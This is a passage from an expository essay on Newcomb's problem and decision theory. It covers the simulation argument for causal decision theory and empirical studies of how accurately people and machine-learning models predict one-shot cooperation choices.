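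$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 500{,}000 - 500 = 499{,}500$$

A CDT agent who might be the simulation takes one box. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is worse if she is the simulation. She doesn't need to know what her counterpart does, because it doesn't change how much she gains by one-boxing if she is the simulation, or how much she loses if she isn't.

She doesn't need even odds of being the simulation either. If *s* is her probability of being simulated, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000*s* is greater than 1,000(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* is above 1/1,001. FQxI's *Outside the Box*, an article about the puzzle, advises people always to assume that they are the simulation, which is a much stronger belief than she needs.

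With a perfect simulation, an FDT agent values one-boxing at $999,000 more than two-boxing, exactly twice the CDT agent's figure. Neal finds the same ratio between EDT and CDT and explains that two agents face the choice, but CDT counts the effects of only one. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) draw a similar contrast with theories like FDT. Under those theories the agent's decision influences both her act and the prediction, whereas in the simulation argument she influences only one of them.

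In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. On this definition, a perfect predictor must be running a second copy of the agent. The agent could not tell which one she was by pinching herself, since the copy would do the same.

Neal had reached the idea independently. About twenty years before his 2006 paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, he submitted a paper on it to *Mind*, which rejected it. In the 2006 paper, he also answers Nozick's argument about the friend who can see into box B. If the agent is a simulation, the friend may not exist, and if he does exist and understands the situation, he will advise her to take one box. Neal worked the argument out in full in 2026. He finds it strange that others, including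 Lewis in 1979, proposed simulation as a way of predicting people without noticing that the agent might then doubt whether she was the real person or the simulation.

### Does accurate prediction require simulation?

Aaronson argued that an agent can base her choice on anything about herself, so a predictor who can foresee the choice must know her well enough to predict everything else about her. In his example, she remembers a summer camp, a counsellor she disliked and the candy bar he told her off for hiding. She counts the letters in their names, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. Aaronson called the prediction problem "you-complete", after the computer science term "complete", which describes a problem at least as hard as any other in its class.

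Neal starts from the predictor who sorts people into categories. He can improve his forecasts by recording more about each person, but once he records details as fine as the strengths of individual synapses, nobody in his files resembles the agent. He can use those details only if he knows how a brain turns them into a choice. To reach an accuracy such as 0.9999, he must also foresee whether the agent will recall a particular memory or her pencil will break, so he has to simulate her surroundings too.

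Several of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. One added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew it and accepted it. This seems right for people who settled their view long ago and never waver. Neal can reply that a near-perfect predictor must also be right about people who do waver, but an agent who knows she doesn't waver has less reason to think the predictor simulated her.

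An inaccurate predictor may still simulate the agent. Neal (2006) imagines a perfect simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant follows the simulation's choice with probability *r*, that choice changes the chance of a full box by 2*r* − 1. A CDT agent who assigns even odds to being the simulation then takes one box when *r* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as under FDT.

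Cooper and colleagues describe another predictor of this kind, who is right 75% of the time. He tosses a coin. On heads he decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails he simulates the agent and fills it only if the simulated agent one-boxes. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should assign to being the simulation. On one view it is 1/4, because she always faces the boxes at least once and so learns nothing about the coin from facing them. On another it is 1/3, because on average one in three of the agents who face the boxes is simulated. The expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by $249,250 on the first view and by about $332,667 on the second, so a CDT agent should one-box on either view.

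### The limits on copying a person

Under classical physics, the predictor could measure every molecule of the agent and her room as precisely as he liked, then calculate what would follow. Quantum physics does not allow this. According to the no-cloning theorem, no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state while leaving the original undisturbed, so no technology could produce an exact duplicate of her.

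If thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, the predictor may not need an exact copy, and might measure those features without harming the agent. Neal says nobody knows whether thought depends only on such features. He guesses that a simulation could be conscious and quite similar to the person, but that some people would have a significant chance of choosing differently from their simulations. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, thinks the brain stores and processes information classically, but he takes seriously the possibility that it amplifies tiny quantum events enough to make minds impossible to copy. He also warns that the puzzles copying would create are not evidence that copying is impossible.

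This problem doesn't arise for computer programs, because digital computers can copy them exactly. If a program deliberates in an artificial environment, the predictor can run a duplicate in the same environment on a faster machine and predict the program's choice perfectly. Neal treats this as a different case from Newcomb's problem, which is about humans. He leaves open whether two identical runs of a program would produce two conscious beings or only one.

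### Several unreliable simulations

If the agent can make a truly random choice, a simulation can reproduce her probabilities but not the result. Aaronson calculates that if the real agent and a single simulation each take one box with probability *p*, she gets 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest when *p* is 1, so she gains nothing by randomising.

Neal shows that this changes if the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. The probability that at least two of them take one box is

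$$q = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

and the real agent's average payoff is 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is about 0.99983. Taking both boxes once in 6,000 choices hardly ever changes the majority, and it occasionally collects the extra $1,000. The gain over always taking one box is eight cents.

The sum is tiny, but it shows that the agents can do better by sometimes choosing differently from each other. Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must always choose alike. FDT doesn't need that idea, because the agents' shared procedure can return "take one box with probability 0.99983", and each agent can then make her own random draw.

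The calculation looks different to an agent who does not know which of the four she is. She has a 1/4 chance of being the real person, for whom one-boxing costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, whose choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). By causal standards, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore 1,500,000*p*(1 − *p*) − 250:

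| Probability that each of the others takes one box | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$250 |
| 0.0001 | −$100 |
| 0.5 | $374,750 |
| 0.99983 | about $0 |
| 1 | −$250 |

If she is sure that the others will take one box, her choice cannot change the majority, so she prefers both boxes. Always taking one box is therefore unstable for a CDT agent. She is indifferent when the probability of taking one box is 0.99983, and if it shifts slightly in either direction, she has a reason to move back.

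But always taking both boxes is stable too. An agent who is sure that the others will two-box also cannot change the majority, so she two-boxes and the real person gets $1,000. She settles on two-boxing only if she starts out almost certain of it, with *p* below about 0.00017. From any other starting point between 0 and 1, favouring whichever option looks better as she deliberates would move *p* towards 0.99983. An FDT agent compares whole policies and chooses the better one wherever she starts.

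*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves the general result for a wide class of problems. When CDT is combined with SIA, the rule that gave 1/3 in the coin example, the best policy always passes CDT's test, though worse policies can pass it too.

### What the simulation has to be like

The argument assumes that the simulation has experiences like the agent's. Neal accepts functionalism, the view that anything that functions like a mind has a mind's experiences. An agent who rejects functionalism may hold that a simulation has no experiences, and Neal agrees that such a simulation should be treated like a forecast from categories. This agent knows that she has experiences, so she concludes that she is real, and under CDT she takes both boxes. The simulation goes through the same steps, also concludes that it is real, and takes both boxes, so she finds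 box B empty. An FDT agent takes one box whether or not the simulation is conscious, because the simulation's output depends on what her procedure returns.

The argument also depends on the simulated agent caring about the real person's money. The predictor will probably switch her off once she has chosen, so she will never spend any of it. If she cares only about herself, she should ignore the possibility that she is the simulation, since nothing she chooses as a simulation can benefit her. In that case, CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Aaronson wrote in a comment on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* that he had implicitly assumed the simulation and the real person had the same interests, and the student admits in the post that the theory may fail here.

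Neal finds it bizarre for a simulation to have no sympathy for someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to hers. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so anyone so narrowly selfish would have no reason to care about her own future either. A selfish agent could answer that her future self will develop from her present self, while the real person will not develop from the simulation. Still, the argument needs very little sympathy. If a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, she takes one box as long as, as a simulation, she would value a dollar for the real person more than a thousandth as much as a dollar for herself. In his 2006 paper, Neal also suggests avoiding the issue by supposing that she always meant to give the money to charity.

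One might object that Newcomb's problem requires the agent to know the set-up, so an agent who doubts whether the boxes are already set up isn't facing it. Neal says that if the problem does require this, no version of it with a near-perfect predictor is possible.

### Which disagreements disappear

CDT and FDT agree about a simulated Newcomb problem because the agent might be the simulation, whose choice causally affects what goes in box B. They can also agree when she has already seen the prediction. If the simulated agent and the real one both see two full transparent boxes, the real agent can't infer from seeing the million that she is real. Her probability of being the simulation is at least one half, so a CDT agent leaves the $1,000.

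*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the argument to counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $1,000,000, but only if he forecasts that she would have paid on tails. An FDT agent pays, but a CDT agent who is sure the coin landed tails refuses. Now suppose he forecasts by simulating her, and runs the simulation only when the coin lands heads. An agent who hears the request is then equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $499,950 more than refusing, so a CDT agent pays too.

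In MacAskill's Bomb case, the theories come closer to agreeing if the simulated agent also sees the bomb and the note. If a CDT agent expects to take the right-hand box, she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking the left one would save $100 if she is simulated and kill her if she is real, so she takes the right one. If she expects to take the left-hand box, she is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent would almost never see a bomb. Switching to the right one would put a bomb in the box the real agent is going to take, so she takes the left one. CDT therefore approves of whichever box she expects to take, while FDT still recommends the left one.

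The simulation argument does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma between twins. It works because the agent and her simulation want money for the same person, whereas each twin wants it for herself. Even a twin who has forgotten which one she is knows that defecting brings her $1,000 and that any loss falls on the other.

The theories also disagree when the agent has no reason to think anyone simulated her. A predictor might read a program's source code and prove whether it returns "one-box" without running it. Because the predictor never runs the program, the program cannot be inside the proof in any ordinary sense, so under CDT it takes both boxes. Under FDT it takes only one, because what the predictor can prove depends on what the procedure returns.

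The two theories can agree even when the agent has evidence that she is real. Suppose that after the forecast, a trustworthy guard tells the real agent that she is not a simulation. If the simulation heard no such message and took one box, both theories recommend taking both boxes, because her response to the message affects only her own act. She leaves with $1,001,000. If the predictor gave the simulation the same message, the message is no longer good evidence that she is real. A CDT agent who believes it anyway takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while an FDT agent takes one.

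Cooper and colleagues suggest that a causal theorist might go further and have the agent think that she could be the prediction itself, even if the predictor does not literally simulate her. On their view, whether something counts as her would depend only on how it behaves. They prove that CDT can then permit the best policy in many problems, including some with twins, provided that the other system's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities of choosing each option. For some problems with sudden jumps, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to being the prediction always works. Nozick's rule about random choices creates such a jump, since box B goes from full to empty as soon as she gives two-boxing any chance.

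This extension removes more of the disagreement, but the causal theorist must now say which systems behave enough like the agent for her to suspect that she is one of them, a difficulty that FDT already has. He must also explain why, if she were her twin's reasoning, she would choose for her own benefit and not her twin's.

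## How well people predict each other's one-shot choices

Nobody can simulate a person yet, so the predictors people meet are other people, who form an impression by talking with them. Psychologists and economists have tested how well such impressions predict choices, mostly with prisoner's dilemmas that each pair plays only once.

### Forecasts after a conversation

In the best-known experiment, published in 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 strangers into groups of three and let each group talk for half an hour. The players knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator got $3 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player also forecast what the other two would do, though anyone who planned to defect had a reason to hide it.

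Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and pooled the results with Frank's and with two replications, by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). They measured how well people tell cooperators from defectors by the odds ratio, *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *b*/(1 − *b*), where *a* is the probability that a forecaster expects cooperation from someone who goes on to cooperate, and *b* is the probability that a forecaster expects it from someone who goes on to defect. The ratio is 1 if forecasters can't tell the two groups apart.

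| Experiment | Players | Forecasts | Contact | Result (odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | 99 | 198 | Threes, 30 minutes | 11 points above chance |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Reed and colleagues | 158 | 158 | Pairs, 10 minutes | Above chance |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 168 | Threes or fours, 25 minutes | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
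| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 167 | Threes, 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 283 | Pairs or threes, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |

The pooled odds ratio is 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. This is a small effect by the usual rules of thumb, and the experiments' results differ by more than sampling error would explain. The stakes were also small, since no player could win more than a few dollars or 10 German marks from one game.

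Some of these games were only roughly one-shot. The players were students who might meet again, and in the third experiment by Sparks and colleagues, the experimenters revealed the players' decisions. That experiment had the highest odds ratio, and without it the pooled odds ratio falls to 1.99. Some players also knew each other. Brosig's forecasters were right every time about people they knew, but there were few such cases, and in the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues, knowing the other player didn't help.

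Evolutionary theory doesn't settle how well people should be able to predict each other's one-shot choices. Defectors gain by deceiving others, while cooperators benefit from seeing through the deception. According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, this arms race could end in a standoff, or either ability could gain an advantage.

### Why the hit rate misleads

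Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object to how Frank and Brosig defined chance. Both used a baseline guesser who forecasts cooperation as often as the forecasters did but picks the people at random. When most people cooperate, anyone can beat this baseline by forecasting cooperation every time. According to Belot and colleagues, the forecasters in both experiments did no better than that rule.

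Suppose that 75 of 100 players cooperate. One forecaster expects everybody to cooperate, so he is right 75 times. A second expects cooperation from 65 of the 75 cooperators and 15 of the 25 defectors. He is right about 65 cooperators and 10 defectors, so he is also right 75 times. Someone who predicted cooperation for 80 players chosen at random, and defection for the rest, would be right 65 times on average.

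The second forecaster is 10 points above chance by Frank's standard and no better than the simple rule by Belot's. Both comparisons are correct. If he were paid for each correct forecast, he would earn no more than someone following the simple rule. But he treats cooperators and defectors differently, since *a* is 0.87 and *b* is 0.60, while for the first forecaster both equal 1. A player who wants to know whether cooperating will get her better treatment needs the difference between *a* and *b*, which the hit rate doesn't show.

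One can calculate *a* − *b* from Frank's measure. If *q* is the share of players who cooperate, a forecaster's lead over the random guesser equals 2*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*). A lead of 11 percentage points therefore means that *a* − *b* is 0.22 if half the players cooperate and about 0.29 if three quarters do.

People can accurately predict how often a group will cooperate without being able to predict which members will. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), each participant played one of four games, once. The games differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that payoff increased, and participants' expectations followed the actual rates closely. But someone who knows only the average rate expects the same of everyone, so they trust a defector as much as a cooperator,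 and *a* equals *b*.

### When being predictable pays

Suppose that a player's partner cooperates with her if and only if he expects her to cooperate. With the payoffs *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators then do better on average than defectors when

$$aR + (1-a)S > bT + (1-b)P$$

This is the earlier matching threshold, but it doesn't assume that forecasts are equally accurate for both choices. For Frank's payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0, the left side is 2*a* and the right side is 1 + 2*b*, so *a* − *b* must be above 0.5.

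Frank's forecasters fell well short of 0.5. If between half and three quarters of the players cooperated, *a* − *b* was between 0.22 and 0.29, and a defector would have made 41 to 56 cents more per game than a cooperator. About seven players in eight would have had to make the same choice for *a* − *b* to reach 0.5.

The pooled result leads to the same conclusion. With an odds ratio of 2.19, *a* − *b* can't be more than 0.19, whatever the two rates are. A difference of 0.5 would require an odds ratio of at least 9, but the top of the pooled interval is 3.57. The threshold of 0.5 also applies to Brosig's payoffs, to Reed's, and to those in the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues. In their other two experiments the payoffs were $4, $2.25, $1.50 and $0 in Canadian dollars, which makes cooperation harder to justify, and the odds ratio would have to be at least 28.

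Sparks and colleagues, like the earlier experimenters, excluded players who announced that they would defect. Every partner of such a player forecast correctly, so including these cases would lower *b*. However, the test assumes that partners always act on their forecasts. If they sometimes cooperate with a player they expect to defect, or defect against one they expect to cooperate, the player's own choice matters less to her than *a* − *b* suggests.

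In Newcomb's problem, let *a* be the chance that the predictor expects a one-boxer to one-box, and *b* the chance that it expects a two-boxer to one-box. One-boxers win more on average than two-boxers if *a* − *b* is above 0.001. An ordinary person who had chatted with the agent for half an hour would probably be accurate enough, if results from games for a few dollars carry over to a million. That accuracy would be enough for an evidential theorist to one-box, but a functional theorist would also need the prediction to depend on the agent's decision procedure.

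### Forecasts from television

Belot and colleagues studied higher-stakes choices using 69 episodes of a Dutch game show in which two finalists each chose to share or grab a prize, with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that finalist took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. A group of 169 viewers, mostly students, watched four or six episodes each and stated how likely each finalist was to share. They were paid under a rule that rewarded honest probabilities.

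Finalists shared 43% of the time. Viewers' average estimate for the show as a whole was also 43%, but their forecasts for the particular people they watched averaged 52%. Sparks and colleagues also found that players forecast cooperation too often, and suggested that wrongly trusting a stranger may do less harm than losing a good partner.

Viewers' forecasts were 7 percentage points higher for finalists who shared than for those who grabbed, after allowing for how trusting each viewer was. If forecasts above 0.5 count as "will share" and those below as "will grab", viewers were right 52% of the time. Someone who always said "will grab" would have been right 57% of the time.

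On this show *R* is half of *T*, and *P* and *S* are both zero, so the test reduces to *a* > 2*b*. Suppose a finalist's opponent had shared with exactly the probability the viewers stated. From the viewers' averages, *a* is about 0.56 and *b* about 0.49. At the median prize, sharing would then have brought about €470 and grabbing about €825. With *b* that high, sharing would have been only barely worthwhile even if the opponent had recognised every sharer.

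In the actual episodes, too, finalists who shared were about as likely to face a sharer as those who grabbed (44% versus 42%). Both finalists shared in 19% of episodes, one shared in 48%, and neither did in 33%. Viewers expected a stronger correlation between the two finalists' choices than there was. The finalists, who were strangers, showed no sign here of the similarity that makes cooperation worthwhile between twins.

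*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) used the British show *Golden Balls*, which had the same rules and an average prize of over £13,000. Its 456 viewers each watched 20 clips of the finalists' last conversation, usually about 20 seconds long, and guessed correctly 54.1% of the time whether a contestant would split or steal the prize. Always guessing "split" would have done about as well, because 54% of contestants on the show split. When a randomly chosen stealer was compared with a randomly chosen splitter, the chance that a viewer had rated the stealer as more likely to steal was 0.54, against 0.5 for guessing.

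Feedback didn't significantly improve viewers' accuracy. Another 159 viewers learned after each guess what the contestant had done, and they were right 51.8% of the time. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy still say that the forecasts people make from watching others interact are often not much better than chance.

Sparks and colleagues compared experiments and think forecasts are less accurate when the forecaster sees only a photograph or video, or when the players didn't expect the game. That would fit the weak results from television, since viewers can't ask the players questions as a laboratory partner can. But the experiments also differ in their stakes, players and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

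### Catching a lie

The driver in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker detects lies with 99% accuracy. Real people do much worse. Belot and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Aldert Vrij in which people without special training told truth from lies about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results ranged from 42% to 68%, and only about one study in ten found accuracy at least 10 points above chance. Some trained groups, such as federal officers, do better. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, participants were right 52% to 53% of the time but thought they were right 64% to 67% of the time.

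A driver with Vrij's average accuracy would still be good enough for the hitchhiker. If he is right 54% of the time about honest and dishonest passengers alike, her two policies are worth:

- Pay: 0.54 × 999,000 = $539,460
- Refuse: 0.46 × 1,000,000 = $460,000

Paying remains the better policy up to a fare of about $148,000. The limit is lower if the driver is more trusting, because he then rescues more of the people who would refuse to pay. If he believed every honest passenger and 92% of the liars, his accuracy would still average 54%, but paying would be better only up to $80,000.

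People who lie in laboratory studies are an imperfect guide to hitchhikers, though, because experimenters usually tell them to lie, which may spare them the guilt that would otherwise give them away. The Dutch show comes closer, because the host sometimes asked a finalist directly whether he would share. All but one of those asked said yes, but only about a quarter of those who promised in reply to the host kept their word.

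Viewers' average forecast for finalists who told the truth rose from 0.43 before the finalists spoke to 0.53 afterwards, while the average for those who lied fell from 0.56 to 0.52. Belot and colleagues conclude that viewers could tell these truths from lies, and call this the Columbo effect, after the television detective who surprises suspects with one last question.

This evidence is weak, partly because only about five finalists gave the host an honest yes. Across the whole experiment, viewers who started with very low or very high forecasts also tended to move towards the middle, so part of the change may reflect that general drift. Most importantly, the final forecasts were almost the same for honest finalists and liars, so a driver who relied on them would give both kinds of passenger almost the same chance of a ride.

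### When the other choice is unknown

Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiments included prisoner's dilemmas as well as the small Newcomb problem described earlier. The experimenters told players the other player's choice in some games but not in others. Players cooperated more often when they didn't know the other's choice than when they knew it, whether the other had cooperated or defected.

By the dominance argument, a player who would defect whether the other player cooperates or defects should also defect when she doesn't know the other's choice. Many people evidently don't reason this way. Neal takes the experiments to suggest that uncertainty itself may make people more likely to take one box, and he hopes that describing exactly how a predictor works will reduce this effect. Another explanation is that players treat their own choice as evidence of the other's, as EDT tells them to, until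 they learn what the other chose. Under either explanation, a forecaster can't find out what a player will do when she doesn't know the other's choice by asking what she would do if she knew it.

In the Newcomb experiment, *a* was 0.70 and *b* was 0.29 for the rule based on subjects' earlier choices in prisoner's dilemmas. The difference of 0.41 is probably inflated, but it is more than twice the maximum that the pooled odds ratio allows for people who have talked face to face. A forecaster may therefore predict someone's choice better from a short record of her past choices than from spending half an hour with her.

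### What forecasters go by

When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed clips without sound, viewers did no better than chance (0.49, against 0.5 for guessing). So when viewers did better with sound, something in the contestants' words or voices must have helped them. They still missed much of the useful information, since a statistical program predicted clearly better from the same conversations.

Belot and colleagues compared the cues that viewers used with the ones that worked:

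| Cue | Effect on actual sharing | Effect on viewers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Finalist is a woman | +19 points | +8 points |
| Prize is €1,000 larger | +3 points | +1 point |
| Finalist promises to share without being asked | About +45 points | +5 points |

Viewers noticed cues that predicted sharing but gave them too little weight. They ignored age and looks, which made no difference to sharing, but they also missed that finalists who had contributed less to the prize were more likely to share. Forecasts for sharers exceeded those for grabbers by 7 points, and by a rough calculation from these figures, the finalists' sex accounts for between 1 and 2 of those points and unprompted promises for about 2.

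A viewer who predicts someone's choice from her sex isn't modeling her decision procedure. The viewer expects a woman to share even if she decides to grab. The part of *a* − *b* that comes from such predictions therefore gives an FDT agent no more reason to share than a prediction from nationality gives her to take one box.

Of the finalists who promised to share without being asked, 73% kept their word, so such a promise was evidence that a finalist would share. But viewers couldn't tell which of these promises were lies, and a promise raised their trust in finalists who then grabbed nearly as much as in those who shared. Their forecasts depended on what a finalist said, which she could choose separately from what she did. A CDT agent who cared only about the money would therefore promise to share and then grab. An FDT agent with the same goal would do the same, unless her decision to grab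 would have shown in some other way.

In the conversation experiments, the players knew which game was coming, and many may have decided what to do while they were still talking. A partner who noticed hesitation or an evasive answer would then have been detecting a decision that the player's procedure had already produced, much as the driver reads the hitchhiker's face. The partner wouldn't need to know how the player reasons. Sparks and colleagues offer tentative support for this. The way forecasts clustered suggests that spotting signs of an intention to defect matters more than cooperators' efforts to signal, though the differences in statistical fit are small. Predicting from such signs is also harder in Newcomb's problem, because the agent has plenty of time to reconsider after the forecast.

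All these experiments compare people who chose to cooperate with people who chose to defect, so they don't show how a partner's forecast of one person would have changed if she had decided differently. An experimenter could test this by secretly binding players, before the conversation, to a randomly assigned choice. If partners still expected more cooperation from those bound to cooperate, the forecasts would be responding to what a player is going to do, and not only to what kind of person she is.

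## How well machines predict one-shot choices

People learn little about whether a stranger will cooperate from half an hour of conversation. A machine can use much more information, such as millions of recorded choices or the transcript of someone's life story, and it may be able to predict another machine by running it. How accurately a machine predicts depends on whether it is predicting what share of a population will cooperate, what one person will do, or what another program will return.

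### The share who cooperate

For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. The players got no feedback and changed partners after every game, so each choice was close to one-shot. The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers, to predict from a game's payoffs what share of players would choose each option.

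Zhu and colleagues then measured how far other theories got from random guessing (0%) towards the network's accuracy (100%). The Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only her own choice, got 24% of the way. A model of imperfect players reached 82%. In this model, a player guesses what the other will do, works out the expected utility of options A and B, and chooses A with probability

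$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,[EU(A) - EU(B)]}}$$

η measures how reliably a player picks the better option. She chooses at random when η is zero and almost always picks the better option when it is large. The figure rose to 97% when neural networks set the depth of the players' reasoning, their beliefs about each other, and η separately for each game.

These percentages compare theories with the network and don't show how often anyone predicts a choice correctly. The formula also underpredicts cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas. Defecting has the higher expected utility whatever a player believes about her partner, so for any positive η the formula gives a cooperation rate below one half. Yet in one of the games Charness and colleagues ran, 60% of players cooperated.

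Researchers also use language models to simulate whole groups of people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds published experiments for simulated participants. These experiments include Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemmas and their small Newcomb problem, in which most subjects took one box. If most simulated participants also took one box, they would match the human group, but this would not show that anyone could predict which subjects would take one box.

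A forecaster who knows only the share of people who cooperate is as likely to expect cooperation from a defector (*b* in the previous section) as from a cooperator (*a*). His forecast matters to an FDT agent only in a case like Neal's Toronto example, where her decision procedure may be common enough that its output changes that share.

### What one person will do

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test for individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using Claude Opus 5.5, a language model released in September 2026. An automated interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered surveys and played five economic games for money, including a prisoner's dilemma, and repeated both two weeks later. Park and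 colleagues gave the model information about one person at a time and asked it to answer as that person would.

The model predicted survey answers fairly well. It matched a person's answer 72.8% of the time when it had her interview and her other survey answers, and 60.4% of the time when it had only demographic facts such as her age, sex and political party. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

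In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra information barely helped. In reality, 64% of participants cooperated.

| What the model had to go on | Simulated people who cooperated | Correct forecasts | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 98% | 63% | 0.00 |
| A short self-description | 93% | 61% | −0.01 |
| Survey answers | 68% | 58% | 0.06 |
| Interview | 75% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Interview and survey answers | 70% | 57% | 0.04 |

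The last column, and the correct forecasts in the two rows with survey answers, follow from the correlations and cooperation rates that Park and colleagues report. If *r* is the correlation between forecasts and choices, *f* the share of people the model expects to cooperate and *q* the share who do, then

$$a - b = r\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{q(1-q)}}$$

With the interview, *r* is 0.08, which gives 0.08 × √(0.1875 ÷ 0.2304) = 0.07. In that row, *a* is about 0.78 and *b* is about 0.70.

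Always predicting cooperation would have been right 64% of the time, more often than any of these simulations. Even the best correlation is weak evidence of predictive ability, because chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.06 in a sample of this size.

The model seems to have cooperated by default. When Park and colleagues ran it 200 times with no information about anybody, it cooperated every time. Adding demographic facts hardly changed its predictions. Adding the interviews did, but only about 43% of the people it then predicted would defect actually defected, compared with 36% of all participants. A more recent model did no better than GPT-4o, which had reached a correlation of 0.10 from the same interviews.

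Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' choices in the same games. Its average error across the five games was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for Claude given interviews and surveys. But it achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone, which would make *a* and *b* almost equal.

A participant's first choice in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict her second very well either. The correlation between the two was 0.31. If 64% of participants cooperated each time, the first choice would correctly predict the second about 68% of the time, and *a* − *b* would be 0.31. If each person has a fixed probability of cooperating and chooses independently each time, a forecaster who knew all these probabilities exactly would achieve a correlation of √0.31, or about 0.56, between forecasts and choices. To do better, the forecaster would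 have to learn something about the particular occasion, such as how the person's deliberation was going.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what people say they value, but not how they act on it when money is at stake. They propose adding records of actual behaviour. *BehaviorBench* (2026) includes a test that uses such records: a model sees a person's first moves in several games and must predict that person's first move in another. The games include the prisoner's dilemma. Shafir and Tversky's simple rule similarly used behaviour to predict choices in their Newcomb problem. Its *a* − *b* of 0.41, though probably inflated, is far above any in the table.

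### Forecasts from earlier rounds

Centaur's accuracy also comes from a record of choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They tested the model on people whose choices were not in the training data, and scored it by the probability it gave to what each person chose.

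The score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Centaur's average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−0.44), or 64%. The same conversion gives 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. These percentages combine experiments with different numbers of options, and they don't measure how often a model's top prediction was correct.

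Centaur kept an advantage in unfamiliar experiments:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story around a familiar task | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning problems | 19% | 15% | None tested |

Binz and colleagues add that it did well on six further kinds of experiment, one of which used economic games.

In most of these experiments, though, Centaur could see what the person had chosen in earlier rounds. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain how much this can help. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%, and the machines swap odds after 50 rounds. A rule that just repeats her last choice will predict most of her choices, missing only her switches, even though the rule would never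 switch if it played the game itself.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game using only its own earlier choices. It adapted to the swap less clearly than ordinary Llama did, although it had been better than Llama at predicting choices one round at a time. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training, a specialised model beat it at both predicting and playing. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's play was humanlike in three other tests. Namazova and colleagues later found that Centaur missed a characteristic human pattern in the task used for one of those tests, but the two groups measured different features of the play.

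Newcomb's problem has no earlier rounds, so the predictor is in the same position as Centaur before a person's first choice. A good average over later choices is therefore little evidence of how well the predictor would do. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's responses in four economic games. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the most popular response was.

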